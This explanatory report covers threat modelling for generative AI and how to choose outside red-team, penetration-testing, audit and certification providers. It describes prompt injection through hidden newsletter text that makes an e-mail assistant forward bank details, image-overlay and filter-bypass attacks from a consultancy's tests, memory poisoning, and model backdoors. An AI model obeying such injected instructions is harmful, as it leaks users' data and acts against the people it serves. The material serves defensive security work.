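# Third-party assurance and red-team services for generative AI: when threat modelling needs outside expertise

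## Threat modelling for generative AI, and the kinds of outside assessment

Threat modelling is a form of security planning in which people who know a system study its design to work out what an attacker could target, who would want to attack it, how they would do it, and which defences matter most. Software teams have done this for decades, preferably before writing much code, because design flaws are easier to fix before the product is running. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, gives them much more to analyse. Most business uses of it rely on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives.

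The people now responsible for threat modelling may never have attacked or defended an AI system, whether they work for a developer, which trains models, or a deployer, which uses a model in its own product or operations. A market of external providers has grown to supply this expertise, made up of firms, institutes and groups of specialists that test, audit or certify AI systems. It is easier to establish whether these providers find flaws than whether they make their clients safer, which depends partly on which part of the work the clients could not do themselves.

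### The four questions

Practitioners usually organise a threat model around four questions, which the security engineer Adam Shostack did much to popularise. What are we building? What can go wrong? What will we do about it? Did we do enough?

A team normally draws a data flow diagram to establish what it is building. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the four elements of the diagram's basic form: external entities (people and systems outside the system under study), processes (programs that do something with data), data stores, and the data flows that connect them.

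Suppose an assistant reads an employee's e-mail, answers questions about it and can send messages in her name. In a data-flow diagram of this system, the external entities are the employee and anyone who has her address. The two processes are the assistant application and the language model behind it, which a supplier runs on its own servers. The mailbox and the address book are data stores. Arrows show mail coming in, requests from the employee, text passing between application and model, and mail going out. Analysts usually add trust boundaries, lines that mark where data crosses between parties trusted for different reasons. The assistant has one where mail arrives from the internet and another where text leaves for the supplier.

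For what can go wrong, a common starting point is STRIDE, a Microsoft method whose name abbreviates six kinds of threat.

| Threat | Meaning | In the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A stranger writes under a colleague's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder edits the address book, so replies go astray |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | Nobody can tell whether the employee or the assistant sent a message |
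| Information disclosure | Data reaching people who should not have it | The assistant quotes a confidential message to an outsider |
| Denial of service | Making the system unusable | A flood of very long messages exhausts the assistant's budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers beyond one's own | An outsider causes the employee's account to send mail |

The analyst goes through the diagram and considers which threats apply to each element. In the version that most courses teach, all six kinds of threat apply to processes; tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores; and spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied a small company's real system that reads customers' e-mails and their PDF attachments and writes market reports. It has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.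 Under this mapping, that gives 166 pairs of element and threat, and somebody who understands both the system and the attacks has to judge each one. The researchers limited their analysis to the processes that use generative AI and the flows in and out of them.

A team can respond to a threat by removing the affected feature, adding a defence, passing the risk to an insurer or a supplier, or accepting it. Teams can't act on every threat, so they rank them, usually by a rough estimate of how likely each is and how much harm it would do. These rankings are judgements, and competent analysts often disagree about them.

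The team finds out whether it did enough by comparing the diagram with the system it built, confirming that the planned defences exist, and attacking the system to see whether they work. Outside testers are most obviously useful here, though they can help with any of the four questions. If they join only at this stage, they start from the team's diagram, including any gaps in it.

### What generative AI changes

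In conventional software, a programmer can keep commands apart from data. For example, a database can accept a query with blank slots and treat whatever a customer types into them as plain values, so a command typed there does not run. A language model has no such slots. It receives the application's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a fetched document as one run of text. Developers label the parts and train their models to give the application's instructions more weight than text in a document. But that priority is a learned tendency, and an attacker who finds the right wording can sometimes overcome it.

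The same input can produce different outputs because most applications choose each next word partly at random, so passing a test once proves little. If a hostile message has probability p of working on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a message that works on one attempt in fifty, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 18% chance of seeing it work, while an attacker who sends it to a hundred employees has about an 87% chance of at least one success.

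The supplier is another source of risk. Many deployers rent their model, so they cannot inspect its training data and may not control when the supplier replaces it with a newer version. After a replacement, earlier test results may no longer hold. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues identify poisoning as one route of attack, in which an attacker who manipulates the training data or the model itself can influence the applications that other companies build on it. The deployer's diagram shows the supplier's data, model and updates as a single circle labelled with the supplier's name.

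The most consequential change is probably that models now act. An agent is an AI system that carries out steps towards a goal, such as searching files, running code or sending messages, using real permissions on real accounts. Its mistakes may therefore have direct effects, such as sending a payment, whereas a chatbot's mistakes only produce bad text for someone to read. Security practitioners call it excessive agency when an AI system is given more permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues connect this with over-reliance, where people accept or execute a model's output without checking it enough.

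The e-mail assistant example combines most of these points. An attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking newsletter that also contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, which she never sees. The paragraph instructs any AI assistant to find the latest message that mentions a bank account and forward it to a given address. The next morning, the employee asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. The application fetches the messages, combines them with its standing instructions and her request, and sends the resulting text to the model. The attack does not work every time, but when it does, the model outputs a command to search the mailbox and then one to send the message. The application executes both with the employee's credentials, since it has permission to read and send mail on her behalf. She gets her summary, but the bank details have been sent outside the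 company from her account, and the mail log shows the e-mail as one more message from her.

This is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A user can type it directly, or an attacker can hide it in content that the model will process, as here. An analyst could describe all of the damage with STRIDE: the outsider gained the ability to send mail, confidential data got out, and nobody can tell from the log who was responsible. But the six categories would not lead someone who had never heard of prompt injection to look for commands in a newsletter. STRIDE helps analysts organize what they already know about attacks, and they may not know about attacks on AI systems.

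It also matters for the choice of defence. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will stop some injections and miss others, because an attacker can keep rewording them. Changes to the design are more reliable. The company could let the assistant write drafts that only the employee can send, or block messages to outside addresses whenever the assistant has just read mail from outside. It could also remove the permission to send, since summarising an inbox does not require it. These changes reduce the assistant's excessive agency, which determines how much an attacker can take once an injection succeeds. Each also makes the product a little less convenient, so security and product teams tend to argue about them.

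Two public catalogues provide common names for such problems. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit network of security practitioners, lists weaknesses in applications. Its 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and the disclosure of sensitive information second. The other entries are supply chain weaknesses, poisoning of data and models, improper handling of a model's output, excessive agency, leakage of the system prompt, weaknesses in the databases that applications search on the model's behalf, misinformation, and unbounded consumption of computing resources. MITRE ATLAS, from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, catalogues what attackers do. It groups their actions by their aim at each stage, from reconnaissance to the removal of data, and includes case studies.

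A shared list helps a client write a scope that a tester will understand, and helps a researcher compare methods. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used the OWASP list to assess three threat modelling methods made for AI. The list is less useful for deciding what matters in a given system. Its ranking draws on practitioners' judgement, and a company whose assistant can move money may reasonably care more about the sixth item than the first.

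### An AI tool in the path of an attack: Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted the next day, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. In a longer report on 3 November, Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives Binance's account of the theft. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, the systems that hold and move its crypto, clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his machine and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he and his colleagues did. In September, a second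 engineer interviewed for a fake job and downloaded a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to take over the machines of two employees who worked on the wallets, including the engineer from June. Nine days later, they launched the theft from the other employee's computer, using the June engineer's stolen credentials.

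The first large transfers took four minutes, and the last came nearly four hours after the attack began, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The FBI has blamed a North Korean group. Constantin (2026) notes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that North Korea denies it.

Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne explains how the attackers misused the AI tool, so there is no basis for calling it a prompt injection. Someone with control of an employee's computer may simply have used the tool as that employee could. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The relevant fact for threat modelling is that an internal AI tool linked one engineer's laptop to the machines of people with far more sensitive jobs. On a data flow diagram, the tool would be a process with arrows to all of these machines. The other steps Binance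 described, such as the fake interview and the stolen credentials, are familiar from attacks on companies that use no AI.

After the theft, Binance hired three outside firms: Mandiant (owned by Google), SlowMist and Verichains. Nobody has shown that an outside assessment beforehand would have prevented the theft. Reporters used different names for the firms' work. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) calls it an audit in the headline and reviews of security procedures in the text. *Vietnamese cybersecurity firm selected to review Binance security after $6.3bn heist* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) describes Verichains' part as a comprehensive independent security review. These terms can mean quite different things, and a client that buys one while expecting another will be disappointed.

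### Kinds of outside assessment

A penetration test is a time-limited search for exploitable weaknesses within an agreed scope. For the e-mail assistant, a client might give two testers a fortnight and a trial account, and receive a list of the flaws they found, each rated for severity. Anything outside the scope, such as the supplier's servers, stays untested.

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary. In traditional security, a red team usually has a goal, such as getting a confidential document out of the company, and may combine deception of staff with technical attacks to reach it. People who work on AI also use the term for sessions in which testers try to make a model produce abuse or instructions for a weapon, without breaking into anything. A report that a model "passed red teaming" could refer to either kind of work, and a model that refuses every request for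 abuse may still forward bank details to an attacker.

An audit compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria. Assurance is the wider work of gathering and judging evidence that a system, and the process behind it, can be relied on. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, draw on business accounting to distinguish the two: an audit checks a company's records, while assurance also covers the processes that produce them. They name three differences. Auditors look at outcomes, while assurance professionals also look at how the organisation arrived at them. Audits mostly happen after deployment, while assurance runs through the whole life of the system. Audits are also more punitive in spirit and look for failures to comply, while assurance is meant to help the organisation improve. An audit can be a large part of assurance.

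For the e-mail assistant, an auditor might check whether the company logs every message the assistant sends, as its policy requires. Someone doing assurance would also look at the logs, then interview the people who decided that the assistant needed permission to send.

The distinction is useful, but usage is not settled. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have used "audit" for examinations as broad as what they call assurance, and that they prefer "assurance" because it sounds more constructive and voluntary. Their framework consists of a matrix of responsibilities, interview questions for each group involved, a rubric of good practice and a report template. They tried it on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They found the results encouraging but present them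 as early evidence, and they do not try to show that a better process causes a better system. They rely on that as a widely accepted premise, and much of the case for assurance in general depends on it too.

A certification body checks an organisation or product against a published standard and, if it conforms, issues a certificate that the organisation can show to others. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company that holds this certificate has convinced an assessor that it has policies, risk reviews and people in charge of them. It can be certified without anyone testing how its AI assistant responds to an attack, such as a newsletter containing malicious instructions.

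Different parties can carry out each of these activities. In a first-party assessment, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party assessment, a customer, or someone acting for the customer, examines a supplier's system, as when a bank tests an assistant before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is neither the provider nor a user of the system. Kim and colleagues define third parties more loosely, as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, their definition would include a colleague from another department. It would also include a consultancy that wants its contract renewed, and the stricter definition does not obviously exclude such a firm either. An assessor can therefore be third-party without being free from the interests of whoever pays.

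Organisations have two separate reasons to hire an outsider, independence and skill. Kim and colleagues note that many organisations that develop or deploy AI lack the capacity or resources to build their own assurance process, and that an internal assessment carries a potential conflict of interest. These problems call for different solutions. A deployer whose engineers have never seen a prompt injection needs someone with that experience. It could hire a contractor or a new employee, or train one of its engineers, and it hardly matters whom that person reports to as long as they find the flaw. A developer with an excellent red team may have nothing to learn from outside testers about attacks, but its customers and regulators still have reason to doubt a company's assessment of its own product, however well trained its staff are.

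Many assessors have skill or independence but not both. A company's own red team may lack independence, and an audit firm new to AI may lack skill. What an organisation needs from an assessor depends on who will act on the report. If only its own engineers will use it, skill is enough. If a buyer, an insurer or a regulator will rely on it, independence matters too, but skill is still necessary because an independent assessor who does not know what to look for will miss the main threat.

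Kim and colleagues note that third-party auditors may lack access to critical data and information, which insiders routinely have. An outside expert may know many ways to attack an e-mail assistant without knowing that this particular one can also reach the payroll system, unless an insider has shown that connection on the system diagram.

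## What external providers do in an assessment

Outside help with AI security comes in seven main forms. Providers often combine several in one contract and use the names loosely, so buyers should check what a service includes.

| Service | Usual buyer | What the provider examines | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling workshop | A deployer's product or security team, ideally before it builds | The design, through diagrams and interviews | A threat model with ranked threats and suggested defences |
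| Penetration test | A deployer about to launch or change an application | The application, including its data sources and connected tools | A list of flaws with evidence, severity ratings and advice on repair |
| Red teaming of a model | A developer before a release, or a large deployer choosing a model | The model's answers to hostile requests | Scored conversations and rates of harmful output |
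| Domain-expert panel | A developer worried about specialised harm, such as help with biological weapons | Whether the model's answers are correct and useful to someone with bad intentions | Expert judgements, with reasons |
| Bug bounty | An organisation with a public product and staff to handle reports | Whatever outsiders choose to attack within published rules | Separate reports, with payment only for valid ones |
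| Automated testing platform | Engineers who release new versions often | A model or application, using stored and generated attacks | Test results for each version |
| Audit or certification | An organisation whose customers or regulators want proof | Policies, records and controls, against a standard | An audit report or a certificate |

A threat modelling workshop needs no working system, so it can take place while the design is still easy to change. The provider's specialists go through the data flow diagram with the client's engineers and suggest attacks the engineers may not know. *AI red team service*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, covers threat modelling during design, evaluation of models during development, tests of the deployed system from the position of a compromised user, and simulated attacks once the system is in operation. In *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities*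 (2026), the risk consultancy Kroll describes its work for a retailer that had hired another company to build a chatbot connected to its customer records. Kroll is testing the chatbot's guardrails, the filters and rules meant to keep it on topic, and looking for gaps in the retailer's threat model before the launch.

Kroll's other examples are closer to penetration tests. One client's application let shoppers request a refund by uploading a picture of a receipt. An AI agent checked the purchase and either paid immediately or passed the case to a person. Kroll's testers laid text over the image of an invoice, and the agent approved a refund that should have gone to manual review. Another client, an online pharmacy, had a chatbot that answered questions using a database of drug leaflets. The testers got past the filter meant to block hostile prompts and made the chatbot give inaccurate drug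 information.

Red teaming a model tests the model without the surrounding application. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, red-teams models for cyberattacks. Before a release, people with offensive-security skills try to get the model to help them attack a system, so that the developer learns how much help a real attacker would get. Some security firms also use "red teaming" for exercises that test the client's staff as well. CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services* includes sessions in which one team attacks the AI system while a "blue team" of defenders tries to detect the attack and respond.

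Security specialists can't judge every kind of harm. They can make a pharmacy's chatbot contradict a patient leaflet, but a pharmacist has to judge whether the wrong answer would hurt anyone. Developers also convene panels of biologists or chemists, because a convincing recipe for a weapon may not work in a laboratory.

Bug bounties bring in many more people, at a price that depends on what they find. But bounty hunters test what they expect to be paid for, and they report successes rather than failed attempts. The organisation doesn't learn which parts of its system nobody tried, so a month with few reports is hard to interpret.

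Tests run on automated platforms are the easiest to repeat. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares the published features of ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms, but includes no test results of its own. Nvidia's garak scans a model for leaks, injections and jailbreaks (wordings that get a model past its safety rules), while Microsoft's PyRIT lets a security team script attacks that run over several turns of conversation. Agent Security Index advises buyers to check whether a tool can attack their real application and whether it covers injections hidden in documents and web pages.

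An auditor works mostly from documents, interviews and samples of records. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that writes security guidance, has published a catalogue of safeguards called the AI Controls Matrix. It says its auditing guidelines give auditors procedures for checking whether an application's developers have put those safeguards in place.

### The eight phases of an engagement

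OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides an engagement into planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the same sequence in July, when the draft was open for public comment, though the final text may differ in detail. The e-mail assistant from the previous section, which reads an employee's mail and can send messages in her name, can serve as an example of a client's system.

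In planning, the client and the provider set objectives, choose people with the right skills and agree on rules of engagement. The client might supply a test mailbox of invented messages, forbid attacks on the model supplier's servers, and name someone who can stop the test at any hour. They also need to agree on what the testers may do with the client's data, because testers now use AI themselves. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing by CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security firms. In this kind of test, testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular client. Of the providers surveyed, 81% used AI beyond experiments, 92% thought that sending client information to an outside AI service requires the client's explicit approval, and 62% thought the same of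 letting AI take testing actions on its own. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about such autonomous actions allow them, though one commercial provider does. The sample is small and leans towards financial services, but a client in any industry has reason to put these permissions in the contract.

Planning also determines which attackers the test will imitate. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks are essential for testing the building, but they look suspicious on someone trying to talk his way past the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test can give it a false sense of security. Similarly, a client that worries only about outsiders attacking the e-mail assistant may get a clean report on a system that any dishonest employee could abuse.

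Reconnaissance means learning about the target before attacking it. In NeuralTrust's example, testers use the way a system refuses unsafe requests to infer which model family powers it. This helps because they often know prompts that have worked against related models.

In attack surface mapping, the testers map every point where someone could reach or influence the system, along with its trust boundaries, data flows and guardrails. They then check the map against lists of known threats to produce a test plan. This amounts to threat modelling, and it lets the testers correct the client's own diagram of the system. For example, they might add attachments, calendar invitations and senders' display names to a diagram that showed only "incoming mail".

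During exploitation, the testers carry out the attack. They send newsletters with hidden instructions, reword the instructions that fail, and try hiding them in images and attached files. The draft manual also covers jailbreaks, poisoning of training data or of the documents an application searches, and model extraction, where an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers. For each successful attack, the testers should keep the exact input, the model version and the number of attempts, or the client's engineers may not be able to reproduce it.

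The persistence phase examines whether an attack outlasts the conversation it began in. If the assistant keeps notes on the employee's preferences, a malicious newsletter could make it record a false address for the accounts department. The damage would come a week later, when the employee asks it to send an invoice there. Testers who start each trial with a fresh account would miss this. Testers also try to escalate, pushing the system into actions it should refuse to take for them.

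In an impact assessment, the testers establish what data a successful attack exposed and how far it could spread, then rate its severity on a consistent scale. The same prompt injection might be minor if the assistant can only write summaries, but critical if it can forward bank details.

Reports need figures that other people can check. NeuralTrust lists several measures from the draft manual. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work, while pass@k, in this setting, is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. The message in the previous section that works on one attempt in fifty has a pass@100 of about 87%, so its success rate of 2% can make the risk look tolerable if reported alone. For filters, recall is the share of real attacks caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages blocked by mistake. Executives, engineers and compliance staff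 need different amounts of this detail. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* treats the report of test results and the final report as separate documents.

Clients do most of the remediation, and they leave some findings unrepaired. The draft manual calls for testers to pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, such as a monitoring rule, and to add the attack to the automatic tests that engineers run on every new version. The last step in OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a separate guide from the same organisation, is to retest the repairs.

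A retest can require many attempts. If an injection works 2% of the time, ten tries will usually miss it even if the repair did nothing. To have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, testers need 149 attempts, the smallest n for which 1 − 0.98^n is at least 0.95. They should also vary the wording, since a filter may block only the original message, and confirm that the assistant can still summarise harmless newsletters.

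### How access limits the findings

Testers can work with three broad levels of access, known in security as black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box testers see only outputs. They use the assistant as a customer or an outsider would, and judge it by its replies and any mail it sends. Grey-box testers also have design documents and logs. White-box testers have the full internals, including source code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

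A tester who sees only the system's outputs can prove that an attack works, but learns much less when one fails. Suppose a hidden instruction causes the model to forward a message, but a briefly overloaded mail server rejects the address. The tester would see no effect, while the log would show that the model followed the instruction and that only the server's rejection kept the message inside the company. The client also needs to know which defence it is relying on, but the tester can't tell whether the model ignored the instruction or a filter removed it.

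Access to design documents and logs solves most of these problems. The testers can read the standing instructions, list the assistant's permissions, and concentrate on the combinations that would do the most damage. They can also report permissions the assistant never uses, which they could not find by chatting with it. Sharing logs carries some risk for the client, since they may contain employees' private messages.

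Some questions require access to the model's internals. With the weights, a tester can calculate which small changes to a hostile message make the model more likely to obey it, instead of guessing. She can retrain a copy to remove its refusals and find out what dangerous knowledge it contains. She can also look for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. If the trigger is one eight-letter string, there are about 209 billion candidates, so a tester who sees only outputs is very unlikely to find it. Internal access gives a tester other ways to search, though she may still miss a well-hidden backdoor.

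A deployer that rents its model can't offer this, because the supplier holds the weights. It can offer its own documents and logs, and in most cases it probably should, because documents let testers skip some of the work that a patient attacker would eventually do. The usual argument for withholding such material is realism, since a real attacker would start with nothing, but real attackers also have more time. The people who robbed Binance compromised their first engineer in June and struck at the end of October, whereas a penetration test may last two weeks.

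### Written rules for what counts as a violation

When a tester gets a model to explain how ransomware works, the response may be a dangerous failure or a good answer to a student's question. Without written criteria for telling these apart, two reviewers can read the same conversation and disagree about whether the model did anything wrong. The client then can't tell whether a lower violation count next year is due to a safer model or a more lenient reviewer.

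Oathout and colleagues explain that Scale writes two documents before testing. The first lists what to test: eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The second gives scoring rules for two separate scores.

Graders first score the request, judging from the prompt alone how harmful its purpose is. Scale requires them to do this before they read the response, because a harmless answer makes the prompt look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. They then score the response by how much closer it brought the user to causing harm, considering what the user would still have to supply. A user with working code only needs a target, but a user with a general explanation must also write the code.

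Severity depends on both the score for the request and the score for the response, and is rated P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less help the model has to give for graders to count its answer as a failure. In Oathout and colleagues' example, a model writes a working scanner, a program that looks for weaknesses in software. The finding is medium if the user asked to check their own code and critical if the user named a target. Scoring only the response would rate these two cases the same, and scoring only the request would ignore whether the model gave any real help.

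To catch evasion, graders score the conversation as a whole, so supplying a tool in three harmless-looking pieces counts as supplying the tool. If the user wraps a request in fiction or claims to be a penetration tester, graders score what the request actually asks for. They also count excessive refusal as a failure, because most people who ask for security help are defenders, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Scale's testers write each topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

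The reported violation rate also depends on the scoring rule. In September 2026, Scale sent 1,849 prompts to six models and had another language model judge the answers. A response counted as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. A rule that also counted general explanations could have raised these rates for the same models, but not lowered them. Each prompt was a single message, so the test did not cover attackers who split a task across several turns, which is one of the tactics Scale's scoring rules are meant to catch. A buyer who receives violation rates from two providers needs to compare their rules and prompts before comparing the rates.

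Deployers also need such rules, though theirs depend more on the product. For example, hidden text might make the e-mail assistant draft a message containing bank details, which the employee must approve before it is sent. The testers could reasonably call this a violation because the model followed a stranger's instructions, while the product team could reasonably disagree because nothing left the company. They will discuss this more calmly if they settle it before the test.

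### What service descriptions promise and omit

Buyers drawing up a shortlist often have only providers' own pages to compare, and these are evidence of little beyond what the providers offer. When CrowdStrike (2024) announced its AI red team service, it promised that using the OWASP Top 10 "ensures comprehensive protection against the latest attack techniques". Kroll is more restrained and describes the same list as a baseline that its testers go beyond.

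| | Kroll (2026) | CrowdStrike's launch text (2024) | The service in the OECD catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | OWASP Top 10, plus risks specific to the client | OWASP Top 10, described as comprehensive | Every stage from design to operation |
| Repeatability | "A consistent approach", with no figures | No mention | No mention |
| Retest after repair | No mention | No mention | No mention |
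| Testers' qualifications | More than 30 "highly experienced" consultants; no certificates named | General praise of the team | No mention |
| Price | None | None | None |

Kroll or CrowdStrike may well include a retest in their contracts even though their web pages don't mention one, because many penetration testing firms routinely do. Kroll says it carried out more than 100 assessments with generative AI components in 2025, which is a useful indication of its experience. It also says its testers frequently found prompt injection, but it doesn't give a number or say how much effort this took.

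OWASP published its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* in February 2026 to help buyers distinguish serious adversarial testing from superficial offerings that only try jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the criteria favour providers that can reproduce attacks over several turns, produce findings specific to the client, have a person verify severe findings, and relate technical failures to business harm. Warning signs include stock jailbreak collections passed off as original work, opaque severity scores, and claims of one-click testing or complete coverage. CrowdStrike's 2024 wording comes close to the last of these, though it is launch publicity and predates the criteria.

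Under the criteria, a provider that tests a simple chatbot should be able to hold long hostile conversations and attack the documents that the chatbot searches. For agents, it should also test what the system does with its tools, whether false instructions survive in its memory, and whether an ordinary user's agent can trigger an administrator's functions. According to Help Net Security, a provider that examines only the model's text misses the risks that matter most in agents. Buyers should also get specific answers about how long the provider keeps their data, who can see it, and whether it goes to another company's model.

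These requests are sensible, but they reflect practitioners' views of good practice. OWASP's criteria are more useful for rejecting a weak provider than for choosing between two good ones, since both will have learned to give the right answers. A sample report with the client's name removed is probably more informative than either provider's web page, because it would show whether the testers record the number of attempts and state what they did not test.

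### Certificates, accreditation and prices

Individual testers can now earn certificates in AI security, most of them very new. Korinchak (2026), in *Best AI Security Certifications (2026), Compared by Role*, checked the details of the main ones against the issuers' pages. A selection follows, plus one from OffSec, which trains penetration testers.

| Certificate | Issuer | Intended for | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
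| SecAI+ | CompTIA | People who secure AI systems or use AI in security work | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes, some of them practical |
| AAISM | ISACA | Security managers who already hold a CISM or CISSP certificate | Computer-based |
| GAIPS | GIAC | Engineers and auditors of AI platforms | 54 questions in 2 hours, with hands-on tasks |
| GOAA | GIAC | Red teamers, penetration testers and incident responders | 56 questions in 2 hours, with hands-on tasks |
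| GAIPT | GIAC | Penetration testers of AI applications and agents | Format not yet published |
| OSAI+ | OffSec | AI red teamers | A 24-hour practical exam |

The SecAI+ certificate exam allows about a minute per question, which is enough to test whether someone recognises a prompt injection but hardly enough for them to carry out a difficult one. OffSec's *AI-300*, the course that leads to the OSAI+ certificate, ends with a full day of attacks on AI systems, which is closer to the work a client would be paying for. AAISM is about managing risk, so it is a poor reason to choose someone as a tester.

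Two of the most relevant certificates are too new to use for screening testers, since someone who has attacked language models professionally for three years may hold neither. OffSec opened its first OSAI+ exam dates on 15 July 2026. GIAC is selling GAIPT, its certificate for AI penetration testers, only with an affiliated course until general sale begins on 9 February 2027.

Firms can obtain accreditation too. CREST runs two AI schemes with easily confused names. From 28 July 2026, security firms could apply for independent checks on their own use of AI, including in penetration tests (CREST, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names the first ten firms to pass. This accreditation covers whether a firm uses AI responsibly when it tests any system, such as an ordinary website, but doesn't establish that the firm can test an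 AI system.

CREST launched an accreditation scheme called Security Testing of AI in August. Tarre (2026) explains in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that assessors examine a firm's expertise, methods, quality controls and tools, and the evidence behind its conclusions. The scheme covers the whole system around a model, including its instructions, data sources, memory, connected tools and any downstream systems that its outputs affect. Firms must already hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for both together. CREST developed the standard with its industry, and its members include firms that will seek the accreditation, so the standard reflects what practitioners consider competent work.

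By 11 November, four firms had gained CREST's accreditation for AI security testing, according to *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026): Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from Britain; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore. A buyer who insisted on the accreditation today would exclude nearly the whole market, including many firms that haven't applied. Salivio also points out that an accredited tester doesn't make a client's system secure, which still depends on the quality of the assessment and on what the client repairs afterwards.

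Public prices are scarce. Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compared in November 2026, only Enkrypt AI publishes any. It has a free plan, paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month (the latter about $18,000 a year), and custom pricing for large companies. Several capable tools are free to download, and the community edition of Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, is free for up to 10,000 test prompts a month. With any of these tools, the client still needs someone who can set up the tests and recognise a serious result. One measure of the cost of starting to train such a person is the price of OffSec's course and exam, which starts at $1,749. The training also takes 50 to 100 hours of study.

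Firms that test by hand usually quote a price after discussing the scope, because the main cost is skilled people's time. Two testers working for a fortnight provide 20 working days, and the client can ask how many go to reconnaissance, attacks, writing the report and retesting. The client needs this breakdown to compare two quotes for "an AI red team assessment", because the cheaper one may leave out the retest or consist largely of running free tools that the client could have downloaded.

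## Surveys and interviews on what security teams know about AI threats

The belief that security teams lack training in AI threat modelling comes from academic studies, most of them small, and from larger surveys that security companies pay for. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, so it is a better guide to awareness than to skill. Researchers asked people what they knew, what worried them and how confident they felt, but did not give them a system diagram and count the threats they missed.

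### Interviews and surveys since 2020

The early studies covered machine learning in general, meaning programs that learn patterns from data, such as spam filters. Researchers call the study of attacks on these programs adversarial machine learning.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and to the person responsible for security, who in some small organisations were the same person. All 28 called the security of AI systems important, but only five had working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its own table.)

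Some interviewees also made mistaken assumptions. Many security analysts expected popular machine learning libraries to resist attacks already, because large companies such as Google had published them. Some organisations that rented their models expected the supplier to handle security. The researchers, who all worked at Microsoft, had mostly chosen organisations in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, so the average company at the time probably knew even less.

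For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) asked 15 people who worked on machine learning at European start-ups to draw their systems and mark where attacks could happen. The participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security breaches. When asked about backdoors in a model, one talked about malicious Python modules. Four of the 15 treated attacks on their models as someone else's responsibility, and seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, though they showed no such doubts about stolen passwords.

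These practitioners were ahead of the academic literature in one respect, though. They described whole workflows, often with several models in sequence, while the literature mostly studied one model in isolation. A data flow diagram also requires looking at the whole workflow.

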